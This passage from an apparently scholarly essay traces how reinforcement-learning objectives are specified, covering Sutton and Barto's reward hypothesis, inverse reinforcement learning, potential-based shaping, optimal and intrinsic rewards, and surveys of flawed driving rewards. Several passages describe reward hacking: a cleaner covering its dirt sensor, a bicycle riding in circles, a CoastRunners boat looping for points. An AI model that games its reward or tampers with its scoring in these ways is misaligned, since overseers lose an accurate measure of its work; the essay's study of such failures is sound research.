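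The discount rate also affects what counts as good behaviour. Russell and Norvig left open how to rank a cleaner that keeps five squares clean for 1,000 steps against one that keeps ten clean for 500. If each clean square earns one point per step, the two tie without discounting. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the first earns about 3,160 points and the second about 3,940. Any discount rate between 0 and 1 favours the second cleaner, because it earns its points earlier. A designer who chose $\gamma$ only to keep the sums finite would therefore also have ranked the two cleaners without intending to.

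### Outside the agent, inside the robot

One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It has sensors, an arm, a bin and a rechargeable battery. The learning agent is only the part that decides whether to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge. The rest of the robot, including the battery, belongs to the agent's environment.

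Sutton and Barto's general rule is that anything the agent can't change arbitrarily is outside it, and they apply this rule to reward too. Even if a circuit inside the robot computes the reward, they always treat the computation as external "because it defines the task facing the agent", and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. Since the boundary marks the limit of the agent's control rather than its knowledge, the agent may still know exactly how the reward is computed, just as a person can understand a Rubik's cube completely and be unable to solve it.

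The 1998 edition explains this again at the end of the section on goals and rewards because it sometimes surprises newcomers. It says that an agent should have only imperfect control over its ultimate goal and should not be able to "simply decree" that a reward has arrived. The agent may still set itself internal rewards along the way. The 2018 edition drops this passage but keeps the boundary rule in the preceding section.

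Russell and Norvig proposed scoring states of the environment to keep an agent from judging its own performance too favorably. Sutton and Barto define the environment more broadly, to include the robot's own sensors. Under their rule, a reward based on a vacuum cleaner's dirt sensor is external because the cleaner can't simply set the reading to zero, but the cleaner could still earn the reward by covering the sensor. Their rule helps a designer describe the task but doesn't protect the sensor, and later researchers have studied agents that interfere with their own scoring in this way.

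### Common descent

Reinforcement learning did not take its external standard from Russell and Norvig. In 1983, twelve years before the first edition of their textbook, Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson published experiments with a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Whenever the pole fell, the program received a penalty from outside itself.

Barto (2019), in a retrospective article also called *Reinforcement Learning*, traces the idea back much further. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, according to which an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response that brings it satisfaction and less likely to repeat one that brings discomfort. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine that would make random choices tentatively, then cancel them after a "pain" signal or make them permanent after a "pleasure" signal. In the 1970s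 the physiologist Harry Klopf suggested that single neurons each work to get more of a local version of pleasure. Barto was hired as a postdoctoral researcher to help assess Klopf's idea, and Sutton joined the project as a student.

In Thorndike's law, the satisfaction belongs to the animal. Sutton and Barto's preface keeps some of this idea, describing their starting point in 1979 as the simple idea of "a learning system that wants something". Reward therefore belonged to the learner at first, much as utility belonged to the decision-maker, and came from someone else only when engineers started to write it.

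The mathematics came from control engineering. In the 1950s, Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, which finds the best sequence of decisions by working backwards from the end. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which Wiener used as a counterexample, improved its estimates of board positions by a closely related method. Barto found no sign that Bellman and Samuel knew of each other's work. Barto, Sutton and Watkins (1990) helped to bring these traditions together in *Learning and Sequential Decision Making*, which explains dynamic programming to readers mainly interested in animal learning. Sutton (1991) and co-authors presented reinforcement learning at a control engineering conference as a direct way to do adaptive optimal control, without first estimating a model of the system and recomputing the controls from it at every step. Barto writes in his handbook article *Reinforcement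 Learning* that the word "reinforcement" comes from experiments on animals and the formal model from decision theory and stochastic control.

The performance measure and the reward signal both come from decision theory and control, where the objective belonged to a client. Reinforcement learning also comes partly from psychology. Sutton and Barto thank Stuart Russell for discussions and for reading drafts, and their 2018 bibliography includes early work on reinforcement learning that Russell published with Ronald Parr in 1995. None of this shows that either textbook's idea of an outside standard came from the other.

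In Russell and Norvig's account of learning agents, the critic applies the fixed performance standard and so links the performance measure to the reward signal. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides on a later edition of their textbook, Hahsler introduces the subject with the learning agent from chapter 2 and calls the critic's positive feedback "reward".

### What carried over and what changed

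| | Performance measure | Reward signal |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An outside authority | The environment, as the designer has defined it |
| Form | One score for a whole run | One number per step, added up into a return |
| Over time | The same function scores the whole run | The same rule usually applies throughout the task |
| Does the agent receive it? | It need not | Yes, at every step |
| Main use | To compare agents | To change an agent's behaviour |

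Reward also provides a complete ranking, since the agent can compare any two expected returns. Sutton and Barto note that the reward is always a single number, even when the state is a long list of sensor readings. A designer with several aims therefore has to weigh them against each other. For a robot arm that moves objects, they suggest 1 point for each object it places and a small penalty at each step for jerky motion. The size of the penalty determines how much speed the arm gives up for smoothness, much as the weight on effort does in a controller's cost function.

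Giving the score to the agent limits how the designer can measure performance. A designer who only wants to compare two finished vacuum cleaners can send an inspector to every room, but a cleaner that learns from reward needs a score while it is working, perhaps millions of times. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, needed more than a million games against itself. No inspector could score a cleaner that often, so the designer has to use something a machine can measure easily, which is often a proxy for what the designer wants.

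The reward signal can then stop matching the state of the world it is meant to indicate. Sutton and Barto suggest that the can-collecting robot might lose points when somebody yells at it. Yelling is decent evidence that the robot has got in the way. But a robot that learns to avoid being yelled at might do so by staying out of people's way or by getting in the way only of people who don't yell.

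In return, the designer doesn't need to know how to do the task. In a 1996 survey, Kaelbling and colleagues call the promise of programming agents by reward and punishment, without specifying how to achieve the task, "beguiling". Barto compares the source of the reward to a film critic who can judge a film without knowing how to make a better one. The critic could even judge it from the audience's reaction, without seeing the film.

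The approach also produced early results. TD-Gammon started with little knowledge of backgammon and came close to the level of the world's strongest players. Barto's student Robert Crites trained a program to control four elevators in a ten-storey building, a system with more than $10^{22}$ possible states. After 60,000 simulated hours, which took four days of computing, it beat the best elevator-control rules the researchers knew of. The comparison was only in simulation, but nobody had to tell the program where to send each elevator. A good reward is fairly easy to write for both tasks, because the rules of backgammon determine who has won and a simulator can time every elevator passenger.

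### Chess, mazes and soda cans

For chess, Sutton and Barto recommend a reward of 1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. They advise against rewarding the agent for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board, because it might learn to take pieces even when that loses the game. The designer should use the reward to tell the agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. Russell and Norvig similarly advise, in their third edition, basing the measure on what people want in the environment.

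Samuel's checkers program measured the quality of its play by its advantage in pieces. Sutton and Barto warn against using such a proxy, although Barto says this one is highly correlated with winning. The program learned to beat Samuel but not to play like an expert. The proxy may have held it back, but so may the small computers of the 1950s.

Sutton and Barto's maze exercise shows that a reward can fail even when it is given for the right outcome. A designer gives a robot 1 point for escaping a maze and 0 at all other times, adds up the rewards without discounting, and finds that the robot isn't getting better at escaping. Sutton and Barto ask what has gone wrong. An escape earns 1 point whether it takes 10 steps or 10,000, so the reward doesn't favor faster escapes.

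| Reward scheme | Return if it escapes on step 10 | Return if it escapes on step 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for escaping, no discounting | 1 | 1 |
| 1 for escaping, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| -1 per step, no discounting | -10 | -20 |
| 1 per step, no discounting | 10 | 20 |

The second and third schemes both fix the problem. The fourth adds 2 points to every reward in the third, which makes things much worse because the robot now does best by never leaving. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes an exercise on adding a constant $c$ to every reward. In a task that never ends, every state's value rises by $c/(1-\gamma)$ and the best policy stays the same. In a maze, the constant can change the best policy, because the robot's actions affect how many rewards it collects. The zero point of a utility function was arbitrary for von Neumann and Morgenstern, but the zero point of a reward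 matters if the agent can decide when the task ends.

In 1998, Sutton and Barto suggested giving a can-collecting robot a reward of 1 for each can collected "(and confirmed as empty)". The same passage in the 2018 edition still gives the robot the job of collecting empty cans, but it drops the words in brackets from the reward. They may have cut the words to shorten the sentence, and their longer description of the robot still mentions empty cans. Read literally, though, the newer version would reward the robot for taking a full can off someone's desk. The older wording rules this out but requires a device to confirm that each can is empty, and if the device relied on weight, a half-full can might pass as empty.

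The 2018 edition also puts a price on running out of power. Each can earns 1 point, and each time the battery dies, someone has to rescue the robot, which costs it 3 points and leaves it with a full battery. Suppose that:

- a search that starts with a high battery has a 50% chance of leaving it low
- a search that starts with a low battery has a 50% chance of killing it, and then finds no cans
- waiting never brings in any cans
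- a search, a trip home and a rescued search each take one period

A robot that goes home whenever its battery is low makes two searches per trip on average. If each search finds 6 cans, it earns 12 points every three periods. A robot that keeps going until its battery dies makes three successful searches and one failed one on average, so it earns 18 - 3 = 15 points every four periods.

| Cans per successful search | Points per period if it goes home | Points per period if it runs flat |
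|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.00 | 3.75 |
| 12 | 8.00 | 8.25 |

Under the same reward, a robot that maximizes its long-run average reward should go home to recharge in the tidier office, but run its battery flat and wait for a rescue in the messier one. Waiting for a rescue is sensible if carrying the robot back really is no more trouble to people than picking up three cans. If the designer chose -3 for a rescue just to mean "avoid this", the reward does not match the designer's intent.

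### A separate reward for every environment

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) use an outside reward to measure the intelligence of any machine. They define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent with one built-in goal would be too limited for this test, and explaining each goal in words would exclude agents without language. So they have every environment send the agent a reward between 0 and 1 that indicates how good its situation is. In one of their examples, the reward is 0 for cold, 1 for warm, 0.3 for hot and 0 for roasting.

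The agent's goal is always to get as much reward as possible, but what it must do to get that reward depends on the environment. A tester therefore sets a new goal by defining a new environment. Two taxis on the same roads would be in different environments if one had a crash penalty of 500,000 points and the other a penalty of a million.

Legg and Hutter also had to decide how to compare early and late rewards. In one of their examples, the agent chooses 0 or 1 in each cycle and gets its choice as its reward. The first agent chooses at random. The second always chooses 0 for 100 cycles, always chooses 1 until cycle 5,000, and then chooses at random. After 100 cycles, the first agent leads by an expected 50 points to 0. After 5,000, it trails by 2,500 to 4,900. Which agent is better depends on how much the tester cares about the short term. A discount rate would express that preference, but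 they wanted a single test, not a different test for each rate. They therefore require every environment to pay out no more than 1 in total:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ the environment and $r_i$ the reward in cycle $i$. An environment might offer up to 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second and so on, which favours an agent that succeeds early. This removes the discount rate from the formula, but whoever writes the environment still has to decide how much early success is worth.

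They acknowledge that a universe contains no notion of reward for particular agents. Strictly, they say, reward is "an interpretation of the state of the environment", and the most accurate model would have a separate goal system to interpret that state. For convenience, they include that system in the environment. They keep it out of the agent because a perfect agent could otherwise give itself the maximum reward forever, which they say humans can't easily do without drugs.

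Their framework makes the source of the objective explicit but gives no reason to prefer one objective to another. An agent gets credit for succeeding in an environment that rewards spreading dirt, just as it does in one that rewards cleaning. This is suitable for measuring ability but would be a poor way to choose what a real machine should do, since the reward would then have to come from people with some stake in the result.

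### The reward hypothesis and the design of rewards

In the 1998 edition, Sutton and Barto described reward as a flexible and widely applicable way to express goals. In the 2018 edition, they added the stronger claim that people can usefully understand any goal or purpose as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", called the reward. They call this claim the reward hypothesis.

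A scalar is a single number, so the hypothesis implies that every consideration that matters to a goal can be measured on one scale. "Cumulative sum" means the value of a course of events is the total of the values of its steps. "Expected value" means a guaranteed return of 50 is as good as an even chance of 0 or 100. "Received" means the agent gets the signal, which Russell and Norvig's definition did not require.

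The hypothesis is that a suitable reward exists for any goal, which is a much weaker claim than that a designer can find it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* supports it with examples such as walking, escaping mazes, collecting cans and playing chess. These examples show that the method is useful, but they can't establish a claim about all goals. The chapter acknowledges that the framework may not usefully represent every decision-learning problem, and it includes an exercise in which students look for exceptions. Proofs about which goals a reward can express came later.

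The 2018 edition, which has more than 500 pages, covers how to find a good reward in about three pages near the end. Sutton and Barto (2018) say there that designers often work by informal trial and error. If the agent learns too slowly or learns the wrong thing, the designer adjusts the reward and tries again, judging the results by the same criteria they are trying to translate into a reward.

The designer's judgement again plays much the same role as Russell and Norvig's performance measure. It comes from outside, the agent never receives it, and the designer uses it to decide whether the agent is good enough. The reward is a tool for producing behaviour that meets this standard, and it can change during training. In shaping, a technique the psychologist B. F. Skinner used with animals, the trainer first rewards something easy and then moves step by step towards the real task.

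Designers are often tempted to add rewards because the real goal is too rare. An agent that gets a point only when it finishes a hard task may wander for a very long time without earning anything. Extra points for promising steps can speed up learning, but they can also lead the agent away from the goal, as in the chess example. Sutton and Barto prefer to leave the reward alone and put the designer's advice into the agent's initial estimates of how much return each state will bring:

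$$\hat{v}(s) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}(s) + v_0(s)$$

The designer supplies an initial guess $v_0(s)$ for the value of each state $s$. The program's estimate adds to this guess a learned term, built from features of the state $\mathbf{x}(s)$ and adjustable weights $\mathbf{w}$, which starts at zero and changes with experience. A chess program could start with a high estimate for positions that control the centre, and learning could lower it if those positions turned out to lose games. If controlling the centre instead earned a permanent bonus, the program would keep receiving it regardless of the games' results.

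They also conclude that an agent's goal should not always be the same as its designer's. A limited agent may get closer to what the designer wants by pursuing something easier to detect. They give the example of animals, which can't directly assess the nutritional value of most foods, so evolution gave them a liking for certain tastes. Those tastes become a less reliable guide when the food supply changes, and the same risk applies to a robot that moves to a new building. Designers can therefore reasonably choose a proxy, but they have to keep checking that it works.

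Designing a reward signal by trial and error requires a safe place to test it. Designers don't know how closely an agent will match their wishes until it has finished learning, and Sutton and Barto expect that anyone with experience of reinforcement learning has seen a system find unexpected ways to get a lot of reward. Some of those ways are welcome solutions that nobody had thought of. In a simulator, the designer can discard the unwelcome ones and try a different reward. Sutton and Barto consider careful reward design essential when an agent acts in the real world and people can neither check its actions first nor easily interrupt it. Wiener attached the same condition to his warning in 1960.

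## First inquiries into where the reward comes from, 1998 to 2010

Russell (1998) argued in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, a three-page conference paper, that researchers studying animals and people don't know the reward in advance and have to discover it. A robot's reward, by contrast, is written in its program, where an engineer can look it up. A biologist may guess that a bee is after nectar, but the bee may also weigh the length of the flight and the danger from predators. The biologist can learn how much each of these counts only from the bee's behaviour.

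### Working backwards from behaviour

Ng and Russell turned this into a mathematical problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Given a policy and the probabilities of moving between states, inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make the policy optimal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward.

Suppose the reward depends only on the agent's current state. The choice of action then affects only what comes next, so an optimal agent always takes the action whose next state has, on average, the highest value, or expected return. Oh, in lecture slides titled *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives Ng and Russell's condition from this in a few lines. If $a_1$ stands for the observed action in every state, then for every other action $a$:

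$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $R$ lists the reward in each state, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $P_{a_1}$ and $P_a$ hold the probabilities of moving between states under actions $a_1$ and $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ gives the value of each state for an agent that sticks to its observed behaviour. The condition requires that switching to another action never improve the agent's prospects.

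If a cat chooses at each step whether to spend the next one in the kitchen or the hall, and always chooses the kitchen, the condition requires only that the kitchen's reward be at least as high as the hall's.

| Kitchen | Hall | Fits the behaviour? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes | The cat likes the kitchen |
| 0 | -1 | Yes | The cat dislikes the hall |
| 0 | 0 | Yes | The cat doesn't care |
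| 0 | 1 | No | The cat prefers the hall |

A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy then earns the same and is therefore among the best. To get a more informative answer, Ng and Russell looked for the reward under which the observed action beats the next-best one by the widest margin, added up over the states. They capped the size of the rewards and subtracted a penalty for large ones, which favours simple answers. With a cap of 1 and a small penalty, their rule gives the cat 1 for the kitchen and -1 for the hall. This is a sensible way to break the tie, but the cat's behaviour doesn't support this reward over those in the first two rows of the table.

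Von Neumann and Morgenstern could determine a utility function, apart from its zero point and unit, because they assumed a person could rank any pair of lotteries. Someone watching the cat sees only one choice, between two rooms. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains that watching the same agent in several tasks can narrow the candidate rewards. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir instead keep all the candidates and use prior knowledge and the expert's actions to give each one a probability.

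The ambiguity doesn't matter for some purposes. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) had a program learn a task from an expert. They assumed that the expert's reward was a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its collisions. If the program matches the expert's average total for every feature, it earns the same return as the expert whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng proved that their program would perform close to the expert's level by the expert's own reward, even though it might never recover that reward.

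Inverse reinforcement learning treats the objective as belonging to the person whose behaviour it explains, and Russell later built on it in assistance games, where a machine serves a person while uncertain what they want. But the designer still has to supply some assumptions. If the list of features leaves out passenger comfort, the program gets no reward for matching the expert's smooth braking. Ng and Russell's method also assumes that the behaviour is optimal, so if a driver misses a turning, it treats the longer route as the one they wanted.

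### The bicycle that rode in circles

Many rewards lead to the same behaviour, so designers can add some extra rewards along the way without changing which policy is best. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for getting closer but didn't penalise it for riding away. As FF (2021) explains in the notes *Reward Shaping*, the program then earned more reward by riding in circles than by going to the target, because it could collect the same reward for progress on every lap.

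Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. At each step, the agent receives its usual reward plus the discounted potential of the next state, minus the potential of the present one:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole run, each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Only the starting state's potential remains:

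$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left( \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \right) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't change where it started, so this adds the same amount to every policy's return and the best policies stay the best. If the task can end, the designer has to give the final state a potential of zero.

Suppose a bicycle starts 100 metres from its target, covers 10 metres per step and earns 100 points for arriving, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The potential is minus the distance to the target in metres. The table compares riding straight there with endlessly riding 10 metres forward and 10 metres back.

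| Reward scheme | Straight to the target | Back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| Points for arriving only | 91 | 0 |
| Plus 1 point for each metre gained | 187 | 503 |
| Plus the change in potential | 191 | 100 |

The potential adds 100 points to both rides, so the straight ride keeps its 91-point lead. The scheme that counts only the metres gained makes going back and forth the better choice.

A designer can therefore safely reward a chess program for taking control of the centre, as long as the program loses those points when it loses control. Ng and colleagues describe potentials based on the distance to a goal and on subgoals. Designers can also multiply the reward by a positive number, as they can with a utility function. Any other change might make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

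The theorem also explains why adding a constant to every reward was harmless in Sutton and Barto's endless tasks but not in their maze. In an endless task, a constant bonus is equivalent to giving every state the same potential. In a maze, the potential has to be zero at the exit, so a safe scheme would also give the robot a one-time reward on leaving to make up for the bonuses it would miss.

In practice, designers often use riskier rewards because they work. Mathewson's *The Reward Problem* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained a team of programs to play the video game Dota 2 using a weighted mix of signals chosen by experts on the game. An agent rewarded only for winning learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress stalled for a while. Potentials also don't always speed up learning much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) reports only a marginal gain on a humanoid robot,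 although potentials were much less sensitive to changes in scale than ordinary shaping rewards.

Safe shaping preserves the best policies for the original reward, including any that the designer would dislike. If the designer of the bicycle's reward forgot to penalise hitting pedestrians, no potential function would correct the omission.

### Searching for a reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the original reward as something to search for, taking evolution as their model. A fitness function scores an agent's whole life from outside, and the agent never receives this score. It learns from a separate reward. The optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness across a set of environments:

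$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbf{E}\left[ F(h) \right]$$

Here $h$ is the history of an agent that learns from reward $r$ in an environment drawn at random from the set, and $F(h)$ is its fitness. Russell and Subramanian's equation for the best agent function has the same form, but here the search is over rewards and the learning method is fixed.

In one experiment, a simulated animal lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners vary between environments. Eating relieves hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to the animal's fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty animal can't eat. After a drink, thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each step.

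Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Each reward assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This one led to the highest fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | -0.05 | -0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The fitness function ignored thirst, but the best reward function gave a hungry animal less reward when it was also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one did the same. Fitness peaked when the difference was 0.04. Some reward functions made the animals so keen to avoid thirst that they didn't eat often enough.

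A second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes of food. The food escaped unless the animal ate it one step after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the animal did in that time could raise its fitness. The best of about 54,000 rewards encouraged it to open boxes anyway. When food appeared, it already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, and started eating at close to its full rate, while an animal with the best reward based on hunger alone still had to learn about the boxes.

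These experiments are good evidence that the best reward for a learner can differ from the measure used to judge the learner. They are less useful as a method for finding that reward, because Singh and colleagues chose which features each reward could depend on and then tested a grid of values for them, which is practical only with few features. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) developed a method that gradually improves the reward during the agent's life.

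### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

Earlier experiments supported Sutton and Barto's 2018 advice that a limited agent's goal may need to differ from its designer's. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) gave different rewards to agents with limited memory or foresight and compared their scores on the designer's measure.

Sorg and colleagues' main example is a bird on a three-by-three grid, where each row is a dead-end corridor. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different one. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. Finding the next worm can require planning eight steps ahead, so a bird that plans only three steps ahead often sees no reward within reach and moves at random. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions the bird hadn't taken recently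 in its current position, which made it search the corridors systematically. This helped birds with intermediate foresight, but made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all or to one that could plan at least eight steps ahead.

In another version, the bird can plan as far ahead as it likes but can't see a worm until it reaches it. These are the approximate numbers of worms eaten in 200,000 steps:

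| Agent | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 2 |
| Moves at random | 1,200 |
| Rewarded for eating and for less recent actions | 14,900 |
| Remembers which corridors it has checked | 23,100 |

The bird rewarded according to the designer's objective did far worse than one moving at random. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, reports a similar experiment and explains that the bird gets stuck because its model of the world leads it to expect food where it has eaten before. The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on trying actions the bird had taken less recently as on eating.

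Adding a potential couldn't have produced this improvement, because it leaves the best policies unchanged and this bird needed a lasting change in its behaviour. Singh and colleagues also cite Eric Wiewiora's proof that adding a potential is equivalent to changing the agent's initial value estimates, which the agent gradually unlearns. Sutton and Barto preferred to put a designer's advice in those initial estimates.

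Sorg and colleagues designed the bird's world themselves, but they also tested a standard problem in which a program swings a two-jointed arm above a line. Adding a reward for the height of the arm's tip helped at every level of detail they tried except the coarsest.

Singh and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a separate reward. They quote a related conclusion about people from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that people who fully understood how the world works would reproduce most successfully if they cared only about their number of descendants. Because people lack that understanding, it helps if they also care about eating and sex.

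If the conjecture is right, designers have less reason to use a substitute reward as agents improve. A designer who gives the bird better foresight or memory should also reconsider its reward, because a strong preference for less recent actions could distract a bird that already knows where to go.

### Curiosity as a reward

The bird's extra reward works like curiosity. Psychologists distinguish extrinsic motivation, doing something for a separate reward such as food or a prize, from intrinsic motivation, doing it because it is interesting or enjoyable. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes hungry rats that would rather explore than eat, and monkeys that press a bar to look out of a window.

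The psychologist Clark Hull had tried to explain all behaviour by bodily needs and the things animals learn to associate with meeting them. Exploration doesn't fit this theory well. Children explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that it leads to food. Exploring also stays rewarding by itself, whereas learned rewards lose their power unless the animal keeps encountering them with the original reward.

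Barto argues that reinforcement learning can handle intrinsic as well as extrinsic motivation. Many people thought it could handle only extrinsic motivation, because the agent's reward comes from its environment, but Barto replies that this confuses the learning agent with the whole animal. Most of an animal's nervous system, including the part that produces reward signals, belongs to the learning agent's environment, as a can-collecting robot's battery does. A pat on the head and a surprising discovery can both trigger a reward signal, and the agent learns from either in the same way.

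From this perspective, Barto sees only a difference of degree between the two kinds of motivation. Eating contributes to reproductive success fairly directly, while play does so through a longer and less certain chain of effects. The argument shows that curiosity fits the mathematics of reinforcement learning, but not that animal curiosity works this way. Barto acknowledges that reward signals are only one part of motivation.

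### Does evolution remove the outside standard?

In their experiments, Singh and colleagues decided that each meal would add 1 to an animal's fitness, and they note that they could equally have counted acts of procreation. Their fitness function serves the same purpose as Russell and Norvig's performance measure, and someone still has to choose what it covers.

Nobody writes a fitness function in nature, but Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that evolution still doesn't fully explain where reward comes from. An animal's rewards may come from its need to keep its temperature or blood sugar within safe limits, and evolution may have set those limits. But evolution requires organisms that already maintain and reproduce themselves, so it can't explain how the first ones arose.

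Hamidi and Deacon propose starting with a pair of chemical processes, each of which would exhaust itself if it ran alone. One produces molecules that speed up each other's formation, and the other assembles molecules into a container. If both depend on a shared product, the container keeps the reacting molecules together and the reactions supply material to repair it. They argue that such a system can succeed or fail at persisting on its own behalf, without a designer to define success. They acknowledge that this is far from a full theory of human agency, and that they haven't shown how such a process could start evolution in a brain.

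They also argue that a machine's standards are not its own if an engineer supplied its reward, and that adding a reward for curiosity replaces one human-designed objective with another. The bird's reward did come from its designer, but that isn't necessarily a fault in the bird. The designer built it to eat worms and can judge it by that. People can't be judged by evolution's measure in the same way. Someone who chooses not to have children scores badly on that measure without failing at anything they set out to do, whereas a taxi that ignores its passengers' wishes is failing at its job.

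Mathewson thinks an evolutionary process could find rewards for machines, though perhaps slowly. But that process would need its own fitness function, and people would still have to judge whether the resulting behaviour was good. Mathewson therefore expects rewards to keep coming from humans.

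## Evidence that written objectives leave things out

Wiener's bottle factory was imaginary, and the dirt-dropping vacuum cleaner began as a footnote. Researchers can also test complete coverage on real written objectives by checking whether they include what people care about and rank outcomes as people would.

### The boat that never finished the race

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, is an early collection of ways a system can do harm its designer never intended. One of its examples is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Its reward depends only on the boxes, so when a vase later stands in its path, it knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) retell this example in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*.

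OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program still scored on average 20% higher than human players.

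DeepMind (2020) attributes the result to faulty reward shaping, because the points for targets changed which policy was best. Under Ng, Harada and Russell's safe shaping scheme, the boat would have lost points whenever a target reappeared, so circling would have earned nothing.

The boat is good evidence that this kind of failure happens, but not that it is common. OpenAI's researchers used the game's score as the reward instead of writing their own, and they didn't check that it rewarded finishing. Anyone watching the boat could see the problem.

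### Rewards for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) looked systematically for such failures in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including all they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied 10 closely, asking the papers' authors for missing details and applying eight checks.

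| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a way of driving instead of a result? | Yes in 13 of 19, arguably in 2 more |
| Does a crash score higher than staying parked? | Yes in 7 of 9 |
| Does it tolerate too much risk? | Yes in 9 of 9 |
| Did the car learn a loophole? | No catastrophic ones; one racing car hugged the centre of the track |
| Is anything important missing? | Yes in 10 of 10 |
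| Does it count the same thing twice? | No count reported |
| Did the designers use trial and error? | Yes in all 8 cases where they described their process |
| Does the paper leave out part of the problem's specification? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through its trip with a car that never leaves its parking space. Most people would prefer the parked car. One of the rewards, from the paper introducing the driving simulator CARLA, gives 1 point per metre of progress. By Knox and colleagues' account, it subtracts only 0.00002 points when a car goes from undamaged to completely wrecked. A car that crashes 500 metres into its trip scores about 500 points, and a parked car scores 0.

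The third check uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition to find the mix of crashes and successful trips whose average score equals that of staying parked. Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip scores 100, staying parked scores 0 and a crash halfway scores -900. Nine successes then balance one crash, so driving scores higher than staying parked if the car averages more than 95 kilometres per crash. Knox and colleagues compared the nine rewards' break-even distances with estimates for American drivers. Even under the strictest reward, driving scored higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

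Designers have a reason for small crash penalties. A car that is still learning crashes constantly, and with a large penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true size as the car improves. They also point out that one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, so it shouldn't be judged by road standards.

Knox and colleagues listed eight things that a driving reward should include: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside. Every reward lacked at least one. They acknowledge that this check is highly subjective, and a long enough list would make any reward fail. The crash comparison is stronger evidence because few people would dispute the right answer. However, it mostly shows that designers gave collisions too little weight,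 not that they left them out, since collisions were among the items that the rewards most often included.

These were research projects, so the survey doesn't show what companies use in cars on public roads.

### Thirty people design a reward

Most designers seem to design a reward by adjusting it until the agent behaves well. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. The team also watched 30 people do it, all of whom had studied or used reinforcement learning. Seventeen were PhD students, and most of the others were master's students or advanced undergraduates.

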